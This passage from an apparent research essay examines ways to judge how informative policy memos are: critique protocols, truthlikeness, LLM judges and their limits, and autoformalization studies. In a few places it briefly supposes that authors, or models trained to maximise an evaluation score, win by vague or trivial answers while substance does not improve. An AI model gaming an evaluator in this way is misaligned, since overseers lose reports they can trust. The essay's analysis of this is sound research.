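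The protocol was tried on eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, 352 in all, and the other seven attempted each one. Of the 2,464 attempts, 1,897 passed the first stage. Questioners accepted 1,201 answers. When they challenged an answer, the panel upheld 566 claims, rejected 10 and referred 44 to people.

The scores were stable. When Marro and colleagues fitted the model to some of the questions, it correctly predicted 92.2% of the results on the rest, compared with 64.6% for always guessing the more common result. The ranking of answerers was also similar to the rankings from three 2025 mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.85 for AIME, 0.83 for BRUMO and 0.82 for HMMT.

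Those correlations are less impressive than they look, because in every competition four of the models scored above 80% and the other four below 30%. A ranking that separated the two groups but ordered the models randomly within each would have an average correlation of 0.76. The protocol can clearly distinguish strong models from weak ones, but eight models are too few to show much more.

Marro and colleagues also replaced the human adjudicators with models, including weak ones such as GPT-3.5, and the rankings still correlated at 0.98 or above. The correlation was this high partly because people had settled only a few dozen disputes. A comparison with GPT-5.4, a stronger model whose judgements were treated as correct, is better evidence that checking is easier than answering. By those judgements, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but 95% of its critiques were right.

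To estimate how many errors the critics had missed, the team looked for surviving answers that contradicted each other. They found 160 contradictions among 3,779 pairs. The rate was between 14% and 19% when one answer came from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% among the four strongest models. This check provides useful evidence about validity, although models that share a mistake will not contradict each other. It does not catch empty answers, because an answer that excludes nothing is compatible with every other answer.

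### Vague answers and trivial ones

If critics could object only to errors, vagueness would be the safest strategy. If the analyst writes that the congestion charge will bring "a step change in mobility outcomes", no critic can show that this is false. Under Marro and colleagues' rules, however, a critic can object that "mobility outcomes" is undefined, and if the adjudicator agrees, the answer loses just as it would for an error. This obscurity claim is the part of the protocol that comes closest to checking informativeness.

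But an answer can also be clear, true and trivial. One example is "next year's number of weekday car entries will differ from this year's". Every term is definite, anyone can check the claim when the year is over, and it is almost certain to be true, so a critic has nothing to attack. A critic of "will cut weekday car entries by at least 15%" can cite the 11% fall in the similar scheme elsewhere and point out that the answer gives no reason to expect more. Surviving criticism measures validity, as passing a verifier does, so an analyst who cared only about surviving would choose the trivial sentence.

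Mathematics mostly avoids this problem because the question determines what an answer must contain. One sample question asks for the genus of a curve, which is a particular whole number. "The genus is a non-negative integer" is clear and true but obviously doesn't answer the question. The instructions to critics include a verdict of "insufficient" for answers that are partly correct but meaningfully incomplete. The council's question, "what will the charge do to traffic?", doesn't determine how much detail an answer needs.

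Some empty claims also have no witnesses. Marro and colleagues note that witnesses may be lacking for claims that something exists, made without an example. Popper pointed out that one counterexample refutes a claim about all cases, but no single case refutes a claim that something exists. "The charge can affect traffic" is hard to refute for much the same reason, since a year of level traffic would not show that the charge *cannot* affect it.

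The obvious fix is to let critics object that an answer is empty. The witness for this objection could be two outcomes that the answer permits but that would lead the council to different decisions. For "can affect traffic", these might be a 3% rise and a 20% fall. An adjudicator could check that the sentence permits both without knowing what the charge will do, but someone would have to know how the council would respond to each. This test resembles DafnyCert's search for a second program that satisfies the same specification. The test would also exclude the colour of the payment signs, since no decision depends on it.

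An honest forecast might also fail this test. "Car entries will probably fall by 10 to 20%" still allows for a rise, and a critic who won whenever two outcomes remained possible would push analysts into false certainty. The critic should therefore also have to offer a more definite answer that holds up when challenged. An analyst would then lose for being less informative than the evidence allowed, but not for admitting uncertainty.

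Professional reviewers already fault prose for saying too little. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires each agency to review its reports against a common set of standards. Analysts should not "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", and they should use probability terms for set ranges, such as "likely" for 55% to 80%. But applying such standards is harder than checking a counterexample. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* describes two controlled experiments that found practical limits on how reliably reviewers can use them.

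### What a reader expects to observe

Critics may overlook a trivial claim, but there is a more direct argument that it is worthless. Before reading the memo, the council has expectations about what will happen if it introduces the charge. If the memo changes none of the council's expectations about anything it could observe, the council has learned nothing about the world.

The philosopher Antony Flew made a similar argument about religious language in an essay that appears in Queensborough Community College's *Philosophy of Religion* and Philosophy Now's *Theology and Falsification*. In the essay, a believer insists that an invisible, intangible gardener tends a plot of land, and a sceptic asks how this gardener differs from an imaginary one. Flew argued that a statement that denies nothing also asserts nothing, and that a bold claim can die "by a thousand qualifications". A policy claim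 can lose its content in the same way. "The charge will cut traffic" becomes "will cut traffic once drivers adjust", then "once drivers adjust, other things being equal", until no traffic count could contradict it.

The argument can be made quantitative. Let pᵢ be the probability that the reader gives to outcome i before reading, and qᵢ the probability afterwards. A standard measure of the change is

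D = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

which is 0 if nothing has changed. The table applies it to the four possible results for the charge, with invented starting probabilities and natural logarithms.

| What the council has read | Rise of 3% | Fall of 4% | Fall of 11% | Fall of 20% | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% | – |
| "Can affect traffic" | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 0 |
| "Will cut traffic", fully believed | 0% | 33% | 44% | 22% | 0.11 |
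| "At least 15%", half believed | 6% | 19% | 25% | 50% | 0.22 |
| "At least 15%", fully believed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.61 |

When the reader fully believes a claim, D equals the surprise that CORE uses as a weight. Unlike CORE's weight, D also depends on how much the reader trusts the claim, so D may be small for a bold assertion made without reasons.

D measures how far expectations moved, but not whether they moved in the right direction, which depends on what happens. Suppose car entries fall by 11%, a result the council originally gave a probability of 40%. "Will cut traffic" raised that probability to 44%, which was an improvement. The half-believed 15% claim lowered it to 25%, so the council would have been better off without it. "Can affect traffic" left it unchanged. Judged this way, an analyst gains nothing from a trivial claim and loses from a false one. Scoring rules for forecasts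 can turn the comparison into a grade. This method requires no answer key when the memo is written, but the council has to wait a year for the grade.

Popper added that people must agree in advance which observations would refute a theory. The ODNI standards include a practical version of this rule, under which analysts should name, where appropriate, indicators that would change their judgements. The council could ask its analyst to name a traffic count that would show the forecast was wrong.

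Sometimes the data needed to test a claim already exist, so there is no need to wait for new data. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) presents POPPER, a system that takes a hypothesis in ordinary language and runs a series of statistical tests that could refute it, while controlling the rate of false positives. A system like this could test whether car entries fell in cities that began charging drivers to enter, even if no published source had drawn that conclusion.

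### Conclusions that no observation settles

The argument from expectations covers only what a text conveys about observable facts, but much analysis is useful for other reasons. Two councillors might agree on every forecast but disagree about whether cleaner air justifies the cost to drivers. A memo that helped them think this through would be valuable even if it changed none of their forecasts. Popper himself accepted that untestable theories can be enlightening.

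Explanations of the past are a partial exception. Suppose the memo argues that traffic fell elsewhere because of the charge, not a new rail line. The events are over, but the explanation may still change what the council expects to find in records of rail journeys or to happen in its own city. If two explanations fit every surviving record and lead to the same forecasts, the council cannot use observations to tell which is right.

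Conceptual arguments are the hardest case for this test. For example, a council can't use traffic counts to decide whether a fair charge is the same for everyone or lower for people on low incomes. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study questions of this kind, which have no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for finding one. They suggest that people can judge an argument more easily than its conclusion. They collected 951 critiques of short position texts on subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety, and rated each from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central the attacked point is to the position and how successful the attack is.

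To measure agreement, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. They worked separately, then spent seven or eight hours meeting to discuss their differences. Afterwards, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less, and only three remained large. In one case, raters held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct but agreed closely on its strength. The raters had instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed, but some of the convergence may reflect social pressure. The result is still encouraging evidence that adversarial critique can work where events don't test the claims.

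Rating critiques by how much they damage a position does not solve the problem of triviality. A trivial claim such as "Some charges are fairer than others" would attract only weak critiques, but so would an excellent argument, so the ratings can't be used to tell them apart.

Critique and later events can at least test different kinds of claims. Waiting won't test a proof, but critics can look for a counterexample. A traffic forecast may have no decisive counterexample when the analyst writes it, but traffic counts will be available a year later. For many of the council's questions, though, neither test is decisive. A critic might object that the other cities opened rail lines in the same year they introduced their charges. An adjudicator could confirm the dates from public records, but would still have to judge whether the rail lines undermine the comparison, and reasonable people could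 disagree. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that some domains lack checkable witnesses and that they tested the protocol only in mathematics. They describe its use for policy analysis as an open question.

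## The case that nothing replaces a trusted reference

On a third view, every check on prose ends with somebody having to make a decision, such as whether the rail lines undermine the comparison with other cities. A solver settles whether one specification implies another by a procedure that anyone can rerun. Without a solver, a person or a model decides, and the check is only as good as that decision. People who hold this view can accept that critique and forecasting catch some mistakes, but they deny that either can show which of two memos is more informative without a trusted answer to compare them with.

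There are three arguments for this view. The first is that every judge needs another judge to check it, and so on without end. The second draws on a problem that philosophers found when they tried to rank false theories, and the third concerns what a judge can learn from a text alone.

### Who checks the judge

CORE needs a model to decide whether one claim implies another, and the contest on mathematics questions needed a verifier to decide whether a witness exposed an error. A council that doubts such a decision can ask a second judge, but then it has to trust that judge. The chain of judges has to end at something people trust on other grounds, which then serves as the missing reference.

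*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) puts the point most strongly, in the case of LLM judges, which are language models that score outputs or choose between them. It argues that a model's judgement is the same kind of thing as the output it assesses, so using one to justify the other is circular, even with a better model or careful calibration.

The regress is easy to find in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) measured how well judges agreed with the "ground truth" on 54 directories of code. Experts had scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts had labelled the other 39. The paper calls this use of model labels a weakness. Some researchers use models to judge the judges, but *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that tests of a judge's reliability typically depend on human judgements.

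*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves a limit on how far an LLM judge can replace expert labels. Suppose a team needs 1,000 expert-labelled answers to measure a model's accuracy with a given precision. It could label fewer and use an LLM judge for the rest, correcting the judge's bias statistically. But if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, the team would still need at least 500 expert labels, whatever correction method it used. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller.

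However, a trusted reference doesn't stop the regress either, because someone has to write it and someone has to apply it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that human labels may become unreliable in fields where models overtake people. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave LLM judges reference answers that the researchers had swapped, and the judges often graded by their own beliefs instead. So if the regress were a reason to reject every judge, it would also be a reason to reject answer keys.

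Whether the judge makes the same mistakes as the author matters more. Suppose 20% of memos contain a serious error. A judge that misses one error in five at random leaves undetected errors in 4% of all memos, while a judge that shares all the authors' misconceptions leaves them in the full 20%. The council needs some cases with known answers to find out which kind of judge it has, but it does not need an answer key for every memo.

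The other reply is that many small judgements may be more reliable than one large one. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) applies this idea by breaking a vague goal into separate requirements to keep a judge's decisions consistent. The gain depends on how much easier the small judgements are. If a judge assesses each of the ten steps in a memo's argument correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to about 60%, which may be no better than judging the whole memo at once.

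The regress argument therefore shows only that nobody can know how good a judge is without some outside evidence, which is less than the third view needs. Such evidence is hard to get for policy analysis. The mathematics contest is not much help, because its evidence that checking is easier than answering relied on a stronger model's judgement.

### Content without truth

The idea that a statement is informative because of what it excludes is much older than language models. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) worked it out for very simple languages in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*. In their example, a census records whether each of three inhabitants is male or female and young or old, which gives 64 possible results. The statement "the first is a young man and the second is a young woman" permits 4 and excludes 60. Those 60 results are the statement's content, and one statement's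 content includes another's exactly when the first implies the second.

They also define amounts of information. If p(s) is the probability of statement s before anyone has looked at the evidence, then

cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

inf(s) = log₂(1 ÷ p(s))

If all 64 results are equally likely, the census statement has a cont of 60/64, or about 0.94, and an inf of 4 bits. Inf is the same as the surprise that CORE uses as a weight, except for the base of the logarithm. Carnap and Bar-Hillel also measured information relative to what the reader already knows, by removing the possibilities that this knowledge excludes.

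A tautology scores 0 on both measures because it excludes nothing, while a contradiction excludes everything and so has a cont of 1 and an infinite inf. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result, writing that a contradiction is "too informative to be true". The postcondition "false" posed the same problem. A council also has no verifier to remove false forecasts before scoring how informative they are.

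The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed that only true statements carry information. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives an example in which a false statement seems more useful than a true one. If exactly 200 people will attend an event, the false statement "there will be 201 people" helps the caterer more than the true statement "there will be between 100 and 200 people." Floridi accordingly distinguishes being informative from carrying information. Few forecasts in policy memos are exactly right, so a useful ranking has to allow for near misses like the caterer's 201.

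### Why Popper could not rank two false theories

Popper wanted such a ranking for science because he thought that even our best theories are probably false. He called the true statements that a theory implies its truth content, and the false ones its falsity content. He counted theory A as closer to the truth than theory B if A implies every truth that B implies and no falsehood that B does not, and also either implies a further truth or avoids one of B's falsehoods.

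In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that Popper's definition of truthlikeness never ranks one false theory above another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives a short proof. Let A and B be false theories, and let f be a falsehood that A implies.

- **A cannot add a truth without adding a falsehood.** Suppose A implies a truth t that B does not. Then A also implies "t and f", which is false. B does not imply "t and f", because it would then imply t.
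- **A cannot avoid a falsehood without losing a truth.** Suppose B implies a falsehood g that A does not. In logic, "if f then g" counts as true because f is false. B implies it, because B implies g. A does not, because A implies f and would then have to imply g as well.

So whenever A does better on one count, it does worse on the other. Suppose that car entries to a city fall by 11% after two memos are written, and the charge covers its costs. The short memo forecasts a 20% fall and nothing else. The long memo forecasts the same fall and adds that the charge will cover its costs. Popper's definition ranks neither memo above the other. The long one seems better because it makes the same mistake and adds a truth, but it also implies a false statement that the short one does not, "entries will fall by 20% and the charge will cover its costs".

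Counting only truths, a fix that tempted Popper, makes the problem worse. If a memo contains an error f, adding any claim c gives it a new truth, "if f then c", which is true because f is false. A memo with one known mistake would score higher with every claim the analyst added, however absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) calls this the "child's play" objection.

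In *Some Remarks on Popper's Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude*, Fine (2019) defends Popper's definition as a Pareto criterion, which ranks one option above another only if the first is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. This is a sensible minimum, but it gives a council no way to choose between two imperfect memos when each is better in some respect.

### Distance depends on the description

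Other philosophers replaced the count of consequences with a measure of distance. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, then "cold, rainy and windy" makes one mistake and "cold, dry and still" makes three. This ranks false statements easily, but Miller showed that the ranking depends on the words. Call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is hot exactly when it is rainy, and "Arizonan" if it is hot exactly when it is windy. Anyone can translate between the two vocabularies without losing information, but the number of mistakes changes:

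| Forecast | In the new vocabulary | Mistakes about hot, rainy, windy | Mistakes about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 3 | 1 |

Ordinary policy measures can behave in the same way as "Minnesotan", so Miller's problem isn't fully answered by replying that some properties are more genuine than others. Suppose a charge moves 10,000 cars a day from the centre to the suburbs. One analyst forecast 10,000 fewer in the centre and no change in the suburbs. Another forecast 4,000 fewer in the centre and 4,000 more in the suburbs. If the council adds up the errors for the centre and the suburbs, the first analyst's total is 10,000 and the second's is 12,000, so the first was closer. If it uses the centre and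 the whole city, the totals are 10,000 and 6,000, so the second was closer. Both pairs of measures contain the same information, and neither is artificial.

A council can deal with this by choosing its measures before it sees the memos. To choose them, it needs to know what it cares about, but not what the charge will do. An analyst who chose the measures after seeing the memos could often determine which memo wins.

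### What this means for policy analyses

Most policy analyses contain at least one mistake, and two analyses of the same question seldom imply one another. One might discuss traffic and revenue, while the other discusses air quality and buses. The proof shows that nobody can rank such analyses by listing everything they imply and comparing the true and false parts. It does not affect comparisons between individual claims, such as "will cut traffic" and "can affect traffic".

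But the proof supports the third view less than it may seem to. Tichý and Miller's result holds even for someone who knows the whole truth, so a perfect answer key would not fix Popper's definition. Someone would still have to decide which errors matter and how much, and an answer key doesn't contain that decision.

Once the council has made that decision, it can estimate closeness to the truth without knowing the truth. The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed averaging over the possible answers, weighted by their probability given the evidence. With distance in place of closeness, the formula is

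expected distance of A = Σ P(Cᵢ | e) × d(A, Cᵢ)

where Cᵢ is a possible answer, e is the evidence and d(A, Cᵢ) is how far A would be from the truth if Cᵢ were correct. The table uses the four possible results for the congestion charge and the council's original probabilities (10%, 30%, 40% and 20%, in order from the 3% rise to the 20% fall). Here d is the average gap, in percentage points, between the results a claim permits and the true one.

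| Claim | Results it permits | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| "Will fall by 11%" | one | 5.3 |
| "Will cut traffic" | three | 7.6 |
| "Can affect traffic" | all four | 8.8 |
| "Will fall by at least 15%" | one | 10.7 |

The measure penalises both emptiness and overclaiming, which neither cont nor a count of supported claims does. Philosophers have not agreed on the right distance function, and averaging sometimes ranks a weaker truth above a stronger one. A more serious difficulty is that the ranking depends on the judge's probabilities. If the council instead gave the 20% fall a probability of 70% and the others 5%, 10% and 15%, the boldest claim would have an expected distance of 4.1 and come first. A judge with the wrong probabilities would confidently produce the wrong ranking, so the question of who checks the judge remains.

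### What a judge can see

The argument from cost and access is less abstract. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) distinguishes internal properties, which are settled by human judgement, from external properties, which depend on facts about the world. Whether a joke is funny is internal, and people can easily check it by hearing the joke. Whether a medical treatment works is external and expensive to check. Some properties that aren't matters of opinion are still easy to check, and Cunningham's examples include the correctness of sudoku solutions and formal proofs. Cunningham expects documents to come with checklists of properties that language models have verified, such as accuracy, consistency and novelty.

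Online moderation gives some independent support for the distinction. The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* reports that AI tools do relatively well when they can judge content from the image or text itself, as with nudity, and much worse on misinformation, where the judgment depends on outside context.

Only part of informativeness can be checked from the text alone. A careful reader can mostly see what a claim excludes, and would notice that "can affect traffic" permits every result. Relevance requires human judgement, specifically this council's rather than a typical reader's. Someone can check whether a claim is already known by searching earlier reports, which lie outside the text. Whether the claim excludes the *right* results depends on what happens in the city. A judge should therefore be able to spot an empty memo with little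 effort, even if it can't tell which of two substantial memos is better.

However, some empty answers are justified. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It retrieved three passages and answered that they did not settle the cost. An LLM judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the answer, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Nobody could tell from the answer alone whether it was properly cautious or needlessly empty. The same is true when an analyst writes that the effect on traffic is uncertain.

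Kumar and colleagues then measured how much access matters. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. On a set of claims, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the sources and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them, so a more expensive judge could not make up for the missing material. Feedback from a judge without access can also make answers worse. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge without access to the instructions, the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas just telling it to revise raised the share to 87%.

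These results seem to favour the third view, but the judges needed evidence, which is different from a correct answer. On news summaries, where many different answers are acceptable, a judge given a correct reference summary but no source article did no better than one that saw the output alone (0.552 against 0.565). Adding the reference summary to the source article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. Judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors they could find with all of it. Policy questions are more like news summaries than single-answer questions, so a model memo might be a worse guide for a judge than the traffic data.

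Trusted references for open-ended work are also expensive and not entirely stable. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested language models on executive decisions, concludes that expert evaluation is the best method available for such tasks. But it acknowledges that another group of experts would produce different numbers, and that the benchmark becomes harder to extend to new models once the original experts are unavailable.

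The access argument is the strongest of the three. No judge can recover from a memo what the memo leaves out. But the council usually has the evidence the analyst used and lacks the future result. No trusted reference for the memo's predictions exists when the council has to decide, so for that part of the memo the third view gives a reason for doubt but not an alternative method.

### What each view predicts

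All three views imply that a checker can recognise crude padding, so CORE's success with sentences like "Adil Rami has certain abilities" doesn't favour any of them. The views differ about texts that a competent author has tried to make look substantial. One test is to give the same judge such texts with and without a trusted answer. The smaller the difference in accuracy, the weaker the case that nothing replaces a reference. The table lists what each view implies in more specific cases, including resolvable predictions, which come with a date and a criterion for settling them.

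| Test | If the checks carry over | If critique and forecasts can replace them | If nothing replaces a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several people or models translate one argument into logic | Their versions rank its claims in the same order | The versions differ, but critics still find the important flaws | The versions differ, and only an expert can say which is faithful |
| A search looks for scenarios in which a policy fails | Neutral readers accept most of the scenarios as real failures | The scenarios help mainly by giving critics something concrete to cite | The dispute moves to whether the scenarios are realistic |
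| A critic advises a judge who knows less | The judge improves mainly where a model can check the critic's claims against sources | The judge becomes more accurate, even on contested questions | The judge becomes more confident but no more accurate without checkable evidence |
| A judge compares rival answers | The more specific supported answer wins | The more specific answer wins once critics can attack both | The longer, more confident or more conventional answer wins |
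| Researchers plant flaws in prose | Evaluators that find planted flaws also find natural ones | Critics find more of both kinds than a single judge does | Success on planted flaws says little about natural ones |
| Analysts turn their conclusions into resolvable predictions | The scores agree with earlier rankings by specificity and support | The predictions cover most of what the reader needed | The predictions cover side issues and miss the main conclusion |
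| Developers train a model to maximise the score | Experts find the outputs more informative | Experts find them more informative if critics train too | The score rises while experts see no improvement |

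## Whether arguments can be translated into logic and ranked by strength

If someone translated the claims in a policy memo into logic, a solver could rank them by strength by checking which claims entail others. Language models can now do this translation automatically, which researchers call autoformalization. But a model that translates one sentence ten times may produce several formulas with different meanings, and a solver can't determine which one the writer intended. Whether ranking by entailment works for policy arguments therefore depends largely on the translation.

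### Four formulas for one rule

In *Safe Autoformalization*, Umut Acar and Eli Goldweber of Amazon Web Services (AWS) make use of the disagreement between translations. Their main example is the security rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." Suppose a language model proposes four formulas, each of which requires something different of every request:

- **certificate and token:** a certificate that proves the sender's identity, and a signed token that authorises payments;
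- **certificate and address:** the same certificate, and a network address on an approved list;
- **certificate:** the certificate alone;
- **credential:** any valid credential, such as a key, a token or a certificate.

A solver determines which formulas imply which others. For example, "certificate and token" and "certificate and address" each imply "certificate", which implies "credential". Neither of the first two implies the other. Acar and Goldweber draw these relations as an Entailment Graph, with an arrow from each formula to every weaker one. They put "false", the strongest formula, at the top and "true", the weakest, at the bottom.

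The right formula for a rule depends on how it will be used. A company that enforces the formula needs it to be sufficient (it implies the rule), or some violations will pass. A customer who relies on the rule needs a formula that is necessary (the rule implies it), or the customer will assume more than the rule guarantees.

### Searching the graph

The solver compares formulas with each other, but a language model has to compare them with the English rule. Acar and Goldweber call this model an entailment oracle. They don't ask it whether a whole formula captures the rule. They ask about the difference between a stronger formula u and a weaker formula v, which they express in two ways:

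co-residual = v ∧ ¬u

residual = v ⇒ u

The co-residual describes the cases that v permits and u excludes. The residual is the weakest condition that implies u when combined with v. If u requires every request to have a certificate and a token, and v requires only the certificate, the co-residual covers systems in which every request has a certificate but at least one lacks a token. The residual is "if every request has a certificate, every request also has a token".

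The downward search for sufficient formulas starts from the strongest ones. At each arrow between a stronger formula u and a weaker formula v, it checks whether the extra cases that v permits, called the co-residual, also satisfy the rule. If they do, the search moves to v. This check is enough because every other case that v permits satisfies u, which the search has already accepted. The search ends at the weakest sufficient formulas in the pool, which form the sufficient frontier.

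The upward search for necessary formulas starts from the weakest ones and checks at each arrow whether the rule guarantees the residual. It ends at the strongest necessary formulas, which form the necessary frontier.

The answers depend on the context in which the rule applies. Acar and Goldweber work through three contexts, and for one of them they add a fifth, weaker formula that requires a credential only from requests that arrive.

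| Context | Sufficient frontier | Necessary frontier | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments on an open network, under a standard that requires payment-specific authorisation | certificate and token | certificate and token | nothing |
| A regulated service that must have two independent layers | certificate and token; certificate and address | certificate | whether a different second layer would do |
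| A trusted internal network | credential | credential, if a request arrives | whether a service with no traffic can comply without any controls |

In the card-payment context, some legitimate requests come from outside any approved list, so the solver can rule out "certificate and address" without help. The downward search then tries dropping the token, which the oracle rejects because a certificate alone does not show that the sender may make payments. The upward search moves from "credential" to "certificate" and then to "certificate and token", since the standard requires each addition. Both searches end at "certificate and token", so that is what the rule means in this context.

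In the two-layer context they don't meet. Either pair of mechanisms is enough, but the rule guarantees only the certificate and leaves the other layer unspecified. Acar and Goldweber describe what remains open with a formula, the ambiguity residue:

residue = necessary frontier ∧ ¬(sufficient frontier) ∧ context

Here the residue covers systems in which every request has a certificate, but at least one request lacks a token and at least one comes from an unapproved address. This raises the question of whether the rule's author would accept some other second layer, which could not have been identified from a confidence score of 70%.

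The oracle can make two kinds of mistake. If it wrongly rejects a step in the downward search, the search stops too early and returns a formula that is stricter than necessary. The company may then turn away some acceptable systems, but it admits no violations. If the oracle wrongly accepts a step, the search can move to a formula that permits violations. Acar and Goldweber prove that the result is safe for any pool of formulas, as long as the oracle never wrongly accepts a step.

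### Results on cloud rules

The researchers tested the method on 64 rules for configuring AWS services. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote ten formulas for each rule, and for 44 of the rules all ten were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert judged the formula each method selected. To establish what each rule really permitted, they deployed configurations that followed it and configurations that broke it.

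| Method | Matches the expert's formula | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Rejects every formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment Graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose the most common formula | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Ask a model for the most consistent formula | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Ask the same oracle about each whole formula | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The two voting methods were unsafe in 25% and 10% of cases. The most common formula failed on a rule that requires logging for all methods of a web service. It accepted a service with no methods, which AWS treats as a violation.

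The last row of the table shows results for the oracle without the graph. This setup was unsafe in 25% of cases and rejected every formula in another 30%. In three cases it was inconsistent, accepting a weak formula but rejecting a stronger one that implied it. This is some of the best evidence that a judge is more reliable on small differences than on whole texts, which is one reply to the worry about who checks the judge. But the sample is small, so even with no failures in 20 cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

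A larger study used 152 further statements, made from the original rules and altered versions of them. A language model reviewed the graph's selections and flagged 13, which the researchers then inspected. In ten of these cases, the pool had contained no sufficient formula, so the search should have returned nothing. In the other three, the oracle's mistakes led to unsafe selections. Three is a lower bound, because the researchers did not inspect the selections that the reviewing model had passed, and that model also served as the oracle.

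One of the three mistakes involved a rule about code typed directly into a configuration, which ended "(Node.js and Python only)". The oracle thought the parenthesis limited the rule's scope, so the selected formula placed no restriction on Java, but the parenthesis meant that Java would not work at all. Acar and Goldweber accept that the oracle's reading was defensible from the text, and policy memos contain many phrases that are as easy to misread.

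A high safety score can also be misleading. In the larger study, joining all ten formulas with "and" passed the automatic safety check on all 152 statements, because the result is at least as strict as every formula in the pool. The postcondition "false" had the same advantage. The graph's match with the expert's formula in 18 of 20 cases is more informative, because an extremely strict formula would not have matched.

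These rules were also much easier to translate than a policy memo would be, because AWS publishes the list of settings a formula can refer to, and the researchers could test whether a configuration worked.

### Translators that correct mistakes

A translation is useful for checking an argument only if it preserves the argument's errors. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether translations do this, using 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had marked as correct. A language model changed each step slightly to make it false. Eight systems then translated both versions into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the prover can prove the translation of a false step, the translator has silently corrected the error.

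All four systems built specifically for translation did this often, and Goedel, which handled correct steps best, did it most. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training is the likely cause, because developers train the specialised systems to produce provable statements.

In one example, a translator treated x as a whole number when translating a false step about a real number x. The step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, which no whole number satisfies, so the translated conclusion followed automatically from an impossible assumption. A precondition that excludes every valid input has the same defect.

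Cornish and colleagues point out that a translator could get a perfect score on the test by turning every true step into "0 = 0" and every false one into "0 = 1". These translations would contain almost nothing of the original.

A different test, from *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026), would catch this. It is based on the idea that two statements mean the same thing if they imply the same statements and the same statements imply them. The method generates statements related to the English sentence and translates these too. It then uses a prover to check which of them the formula implies, and compares the results with what the English sentence should imply. "0 = 0" would fail because it implies none of the interesting ones.

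On 2,183 pairs of English and formal statements, the method caught 89.6% of the wrong translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the correct ones. An LLM judge caught 63.3%, and checking only that the formula was well formed caught 41.2%. The method needs no reference translation, but someone or something must predict what the English sentence implies. If the translator and the source of those predictions misread the sentence in the same way, the method could miss the error.

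The idea could be useful for policy memos because the author does not need to read logic. A council could ask its analyst whether "the charge will cut traffic" implies that fewer delivery vans will enter the centre, or that the suburbs will be no busier. The analyst's answers would show whether a translation was wrong.

### Meaning that lies outside the sentence

Many sentences can't be translated into logic on their own because their terms are defined elsewhere. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a linear algebra textbook. The book uses F for either the real or the complex numbers, but a published translation of one exercise covered only the complex numbers. The translation came from an expert-curated benchmark, and a later group of experts had to correct it.

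One dataset contains 460 statements with their formal translations and the relevant source passages. Four experts linked each phrase to its formal counterpart and marked the links where the meaning differed. Eight language models then tried to do the same. The best, GPT-6 Astra, judged whether a translation contained any error with a balanced accuracy of 93.1%. But it found every error in only 34.3% of the faulty translations, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more errors. A council that used such a model to check a translated memo might correct one error and believe that no others remained.

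In a second experiment, the researchers removed the surrounding text from 146 items. For 85 of them, whether the translation was faithful then depended on the missing text. Astra recognised this in only 28.2% of cases, and usually made an assumption and gave a definite verdict. When the researchers supplied context that made the translation right, and then context that made it wrong, Astra judged both versions correctly 96.9% of the time. This may be the most worrying result for policy arguments, because authors leave so much unstated.

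### Valid proofs of the wrong argument

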